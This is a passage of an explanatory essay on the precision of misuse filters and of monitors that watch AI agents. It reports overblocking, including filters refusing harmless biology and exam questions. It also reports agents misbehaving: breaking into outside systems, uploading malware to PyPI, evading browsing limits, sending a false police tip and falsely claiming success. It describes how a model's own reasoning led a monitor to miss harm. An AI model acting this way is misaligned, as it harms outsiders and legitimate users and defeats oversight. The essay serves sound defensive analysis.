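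In the paper's first two-stage design, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the strong classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The design therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the strong classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The final system replaces the first-stage classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

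The first stage, a probe that takes little compute, also raises the base rate for the stronger classifier that follows. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are real attempts at misuse, a base rate of 0.01%. If the probe sends 55,000 exchanges to the stronger classifier, including 95 of the 100 attempts, the base rate at that stage is about 0.17%, or about 17 times as high.

The gain in precision depends on how much the two classifiers' false alarms overlap, as it does when two detectors are run on the same essay. Suppose the strong classifier catches 95% of the real attempts that reach it and would flag 0.1% of all innocent exchanges if it ran alone. Here is what happens to the million exchanges if the system refuses only those that both classifiers flag.

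| Setup | Real attempts blocked | Innocent exchanges blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier alone | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two stages, independent false alarms | 90 | 55 | 62% |
| Two stages, about half of the strong classifier's false alarms shared | 90 | 550 | 14% |
| Two stages, all of them shared | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

In the last row, the first stage saves money but slightly reduces precision, because the probe misses five real attempts, which never reach the strong classifier.

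The live refusal rates look more like the bottom of this table than the second row. One strong filter refused 0.038% of requests. The first two-stage design, whose strong classifier had the same 0.1% budget on WildChat, refused 0.036%. If most refusals had been false alarms, and the two stages had made them independently, the rate should have fallen to roughly 0.004%, since only a tenth of the traffic reached the strong classifier. Both stages may flag the same harmless chemistry questions. Alternatively, most of the refusals may have been correct, or the comparison may be unfair because the researchers also switched to a newer model for the strong classifier.

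### Do probes make different mistakes?

The final system doesn't require two separate flags. For exchanges that the probe passes on, it combines the raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe's score is 4 and the classifier's is −2, the combined score is 1.3. Neither score decides the result alone, so a high probe score can make up for a low classifier score when the classifier has missed something. This helps only if the two tend to miss different things.

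Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the filters. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two classifiers put the exchanges in the same order of suspicion and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while combining two classifiers helped little. The researchers chose the best weights using the test data, which overstates how well every combination works, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

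The correlation is decent evidence about misses but much weaker evidence about false alarms, because it comes from attempted attacks and doesn't directly show how the probe and the separate classifiers would score an ordinary biologist's requests. The paper does mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

Classifiers that read a model's internal activity don't necessarily make independent errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes on different AI models with those models' written answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers. For one type of probe, the correlation was 0.28, against 0.25 for the answers, a difference that could be chance. For another type, it was 0.12 higher than for the answers. Two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the cases the more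 accurate one got wrong. These probes were on separate models, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but a company would have to measure how much its own two classifiers' errors overlap, on harmless requests as well as attacks.

OpenAI also filters in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues' description of OpenAI's 2025 system cards, the first stage checks only whether the content is about biology, and a classifier that takes more compute then looks for danger. The topic filter removes unrelated content, which raises the base rate of misuse in what remains, but it can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from somebody planning an attack, so the second stage has to do that.

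### Who gets blocked

A refusal budget is an average over all users. Suppose biology research makes up 0.5% of a model's traffic but accounts for nearly all of the false blocks. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% then means a rate of about 10% for biologists. If each request carried that risk independently, a biologist who sent 20 requests would have an 88% chance of at least one refusal.

Anthropic accepted a far higher rate with a later model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a narrower filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build. When the filter fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, usually answers instead. This *fallback* makes a false block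 less harmful, much as demoting a post is milder than removing it, and so justifies a lower threshold.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the early filter on 120 exam questions from a standard benchmark. The filter blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. The write-up emphasizes that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each, that difference could be chance.

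Two testing firms ran into the same filter. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The exam test, however, had found no blocks on 15 computer security questions, possibly because they were easier or more theoretical than Vals AI's.

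In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules in the filter's constitution to allow more harmless uses, and retrained the filter. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". The filter also blocks requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

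Similar blocks affect other Claude models. In September 2026, the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human DNA from clinical samples. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four models whose weights anyone can download, and Quick graded those four models' answers at 60% to 85%. The block hindered a legitimate user and protected nobody, since the answer was available elsewhere for a few cents. However, this is only one question, chosen by people already annoyed with the filter.

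### What users are told

When a Claude app switches a request to a fallback model, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the topics that can trigger a switch, including hacking techniques and some work on building AI models. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, are not sent to a fallback model.

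The filter also checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger it. A biologist who uploads a folder of papers may not know which one caused the block. The help page gives no score or error rate to help them, though precise feedback would also help someone trying to get past the filter.

Users can report a wrong block, but their reports serve as feedback for improving the filter, with no promise of a ruling on their case. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks, and says biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. This can be true even if the filter turns away many honest virologists, because the rules cover virology as a topic, so blocking a virologist's request counts as correct whatever its purpose.

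Checking who users are is a better remedy for wrongly blocked researchers than moving the threshold for everyone. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive filters on several of its models. Verified researchers are much less likely to mean harm, so the company can allow requests from them that score higher. This relies on sound verification and on nobody else using those accounts.

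### Holding back the model

A company whose filter is too imprecise can accept many false blocks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or withhold the model until the filter improves, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the reason, which was that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes. Johnson and Nolan both partly conflate the two.

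A filter that was good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next. A more capable model can do more harm when the filter misses an attack, so the threshold for blocking has to come down, and a classifier that has not improved will then block more harmless requests. At some point it blocks so many that the model is of little use to its intended users. The passage Johnson quotes gives no error rate that would end the pause, so outsiders can't tell how far the filters fell short or whether they have since improved enough.

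## Monitors that look for misbehaviour by AI systems

An AI model can do harm that nobody asked for, especially when it works as an *agent*, carrying out a long task by browsing websites, running code and using other software. It might break into a computer unrelated to its task, or report that it finished work it never did. AI companies use monitors to look for such behaviour, in addition to their misuse filters.

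The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor may read the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the forms it submits. Many monitors also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Others, like the probe in Anthropic's misuse filter, use the model's internal activity. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought do better than those that read only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

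The monitor is often an AI model itself. It reads the transcript of a session and returns a score or a flag, sometimes with a written explanation. In *offline* monitoring, it does this after the agent has acted, so any harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer sees the flag. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. A live monitor can act without waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. If an agent tries to escape its test environment, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

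### Ten bad sessions in ten million

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million sessions, 10 of which include serious misbehaviour. A monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Every flagged session then goes through a second check that is just as accurate.

| | Bad sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
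| Monitor and independent second check | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

This monitor is excellent by the standards of essay detectors. A flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 900, but those odds start at one in a million. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work, to review the monitor's flags and find nine cases. After the second check, the review takes three hours.

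The figures in the second row hold only if the two checks make errors independently, which is as doubtful here as for two-stage misuse filters. A strange but harmless session may set off both checks. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of the false alarms it receives, instead of 0.1%, about 1,000 false alarms remain and precision falls below 1%.

In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

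The four incidents involved seven sessions, about one in every 69 million. The search found all four again, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would have a 6% chance of doing the same. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may be worse at finding misbehaviour that looks different.

### What an average measure hides

The area under the ROC curve says little about a monitor in this position. It averages the true-positive rate over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, and the part below 0.1% makes up only a thousandth of that range. Two monitors can have the same area of 0.99 and be worlds apart:

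- With monitor A, 1% of harmless sessions score above every bad session, and the rest score below every bad session.
- With monitor B, 98% of bad sessions score above every harmless session, and the other 2% score no differently from harmless ones.

If the company can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, monitor A catches nothing and monitor B catches 98% of the bad sessions.

Under a 2025 proposal, researchers who present a classifier for detecting AI misbehaviour would report its true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks, where an attack that exposes a few people with certainty is more serious than one that guesses slightly better than chance about everybody. Researchers would also draw the ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%.

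The proposal's example was a set of classifiers that detect *sleeper agents*, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when given a certain cue. The classifiers' areas under the curve were between 0.97 and 0.99. A reply to the proposal gave the true-positive rates behind the main result, and the last two columns of the table apply those rates to the 10 million sessions.

| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Bad sessions caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
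|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 2.6 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 89% | 8.9 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 97% | 9.7 | 500,000 |

At the strictest setting in the table, the classifier misses three-quarters of its targets, which the area under the curve alone does not reveal. Even that setting produces too many false alarms for many companies. A company that can review 1,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions needs a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and the table does not include results at that rate.

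*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that, in practice, companies choose thresholds based on the number of flags their reviewers can handle, not a target for precision. Some monitors can't stay within that limit. If 0.5% of harmless sessions get the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least 0.5%. GPTZero had the same problem with human-written passages.

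Precision on a benchmark can also mislead, because it depends on the base rate, which the benchmark's builders choose. *StepShield* (2026) tested an AI model as a judge of agents' sessions. The judge caught 95.4% of the bad sessions and flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test sessions were bad, 60% of its flags were correct, which the paper calls precision at a realistic base rate. If only 10 sessions in 10 million were bad, the same judge would raise about 560,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 59,000 would be correct. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting each monitor's miss rate and false-positive rate.

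### AI models as reviewers

Few companies can pay people to read 10,000 transcripts for every nine real cases, so an AI model often does the second check. How well this works seems to depend on what the model is checking. In *StepShield*, the AI judge was far better than a program that looked for suspicious patterns. The program flagged 78% of harmless sessions, so a flag raised the probability that a session contained misbehaviour only from 8.1% to 8.9%.

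*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined *false success*, in which an agent says it has completed a task that it has not. Simple classifiers based on word counts found four to eight times as many cases as the best AI judge when people could review the same number of sessions. The classifiers had learned from examples of similar tasks, which may explain part of their advantage. An agent's confident closing message may also mislead an AI judge that treats it as evidence.

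Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested more directly whether AI reviewers accept the information they are given. They gave AI models short pieces of code, each in a version with a security flaw and a repaired version, and asked for a verdict on each. Some models also received notes from a code-analysis program. The researchers had falsified some of these notes, either to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or to report an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

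False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. A replication on seven new models confirmed the difference. True notes improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

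Warnings in the instructions did not reliably help. Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well at first but failed on new examples. When one model checked each note separately and was then shown which notes were wrong, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant.

The study covers isolated pieces of code in two programming languages, not agent transcripts, but it suggests where a two-stage system is vulnerable. The second reviewer sees only flagged sessions, so the first monitor's message is an alarm, and AI models tend to check alarms. Dangerous assurances are more likely to come from the agent's own statements in the transcript.

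This happened when Anthropic tested new offline monitors on three of the four break-ins. In the worst of these, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. According to Anthropic, this reasoning led the monitor to classify the harm as not real, so it missed the incident, though it caught the other two. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. Reading the chain of thought helps on average, but a company that relies on it could add a monitor that sees only the agent's actions and not its justifications for them.

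An AI reviewer may have faults of its own. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and propose that outsiders test whether those monitors can be trusted. Anthropic's case studies of misbehaving agents include one agent that mislabelled a transcript, and AI reviewers also label transcripts.

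Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic admits that reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed training environments in use for too long. These flags were on the exercises that models learn from rather than on agents' sessions, and real problems were common. During a month-long freeze on changes, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments, for problems ranging from broken tasks to ones that a model could pass by cheating. Neither alarm fatigue nor the rarity of targets therefore seems to fully explain the dismissals. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

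A monitor's true-positive rate can be much higher than the whole system's, because every stage can lose real cases. Suppose a company monitors 80% of sessions, the monitor flags 90% of the bad ones, a later filter keeps 90% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what reaches them. The company then acts on 52% of the bad sessions. GovAI complains that outsiders can't make this calculation. Anthropic and OpenAI test their offline monitors with *synthetic attacks*, artificial transcripts of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic reports only how many of these the monitor flags, not how many reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged, which proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

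### Reading what the model does not write

A monitor can't find a motive in the chain of thought if the model never writes it there. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this concern as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, now concentrates on work that could improve safety soon.

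*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Two copies of a model are trained together. The first receives a list of numbers from the model's internal activity and describes them in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

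That last step matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions. A description could sound plausible but be wrong, and people tend to accept fluent AI explanations too readily. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Like the Turnitin flag in Hingham, they can still provide a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

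### A false murder tip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

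In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about one of them.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the fake tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone no further than the website's records, where it was marked as spam, so the safeguard that worked was the recipient's. The police did not know that an AI model had sent the tip until Anthropic told them.

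Agents routinely fill in web forms, and the same step might have been harmless on another page. A monitor therefore has to be given the rules on what the agent is allowed to do, just as a marker needs to know what help an assignment permits. It also can only catch misbehaviour in the sessions it checks. In August, Anthropic had written that it monitored some high-risk tests but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews one transcript in ten, a monitor that catches 90% of the bad sessions it checks will find only about 9% of all bad sessions.

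After the October review, Anthropic turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its safeguards "reliably catch behaviours like these". Suspending the activity is the safer response to doubts about monitoring when a miss can hurt outsiders. Universities that doubted their detectors switched them off instead, but a university can't stop setting essays.

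### Which lessons carry over

A university can estimate how common AI essays are from the share its detector flags. This method fails when only one session in a million is bad. In the example, the monitor flags about 10,009 sessions, and only 9 of them are bad. If its false-positive rate were 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the number of false alarms would fall by 100, more than ten times the number of bad sessions it flags. Random samples, which Meta uses to estimate how often people see rule-breaking posts, don't help much either. A sample of 10,000 sessions would have a 1% chance of containing any bad sessions. A company that found none in a random sample of 3 million could conclude only that the base rate was probably below one in a million.

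Some kinds of misbehaviour are more common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found false success in 3% of failed tasks in one setting and in 45% to 48% in others. In another test, the figure was 76% among coding agents that explicitly stated how their task had gone. Meta's approach of sampling and labelling would work well for problems this common. A company should therefore estimate a base rate for each kind of misbehaviour, as Meta calculates precision for each rule.

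Unlike universities, AI companies have a huge supply of ordinary sessions that are almost all harmless, so they can measure a very low false-positive rate directly, without needing essays from before ChatGPT. The true-positive rate is harder to measure because there are few real cases to test on. Synthetic attacks help only if they resemble what a misbehaving model would really do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so behaviour in a test may be a poor guide. A model may also learn to avoid whatever its monitors flag, just as some students reword AI text to get it past a detector.

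A flag that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 could never justify accusing a student, but it may justify ten minutes of a reviewer's time. At a precision of 0.09%, reviewers check about 1,100 flags, which takes about 185 hours, for each bad session they find. The reviews are worthwhile if missing a bad session would do more harm than losing that much staff time. That is probably true of a break-in at another company and probably not true of using a link shortener to get around a limit, so the two call for different thresholds.

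A live monitor that stops tasks needs more care, because an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of harmless sessions with 200 actions each. Axelsson's question of what counts as one item therefore matters as much for agents as it did for network logs. An interrupted task is less serious than a lost degree, but engineers who lose a day's work every week will want to turn the monitor off.

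Fact-checkers look for evidence that does not depend on a detector, such as the original photo, and companies that monitor AI agents can do much the same. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the company can check whether the booking exists. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* recommends using lightweight classifiers to choose which sessions to examine, and saving direct comparisons between an agent's claims and the actual state of its environment for higher-stakes cases.

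A company can investigate further than any university because it can rerun the session. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, became much less likely to continue its attack after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A third model had stopped by itself once it realized that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

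Investigators can rerun an AI model from the same starting point with one fact changed, which an examiner can't do with a student's essay. Reruns also show how often a particular model behaves in a given way, which can't be learned about a writer from a single disputed essay. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for real systems.

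Questioning the model afterwards is less reliable, much like a viva. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it might have caused harm, and admitted more when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic considered that claim too strong because it relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. A company under pressure to disclose an incident quickly can, like a misconduct panel, reach a verdict based on testimony alone.

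Finally, companies that monitor AI systems get fewer corrections from appeals. At Adelphi, a student's lawsuit exposed a flawed procedure, and complaints led Meta to restore hundreds of thousands of posts. An AI model does not appeal when a reviewer wrongly flags its session. That makes false alarms less harmful, but it also means a company may never learn which kinds of harmless session its monitor keeps flagging. Engineers will complain about some of these errors when the monitor stops their tasks. Wrongly dismissed flags are even less likely to be corrected, because people inside the company may not notice them and the victims may not know either, as in Philadelphia.

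Outsiders could supply some of the missing scrutiny. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation of the four break-ins. monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover all internal use and would detect an agent operating without permission. Apollo Research, which published the proposal's principles, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Companies could also easily publish the time between an attack and its detection, as GovAI requests, which was 72 days for the false murder tip.
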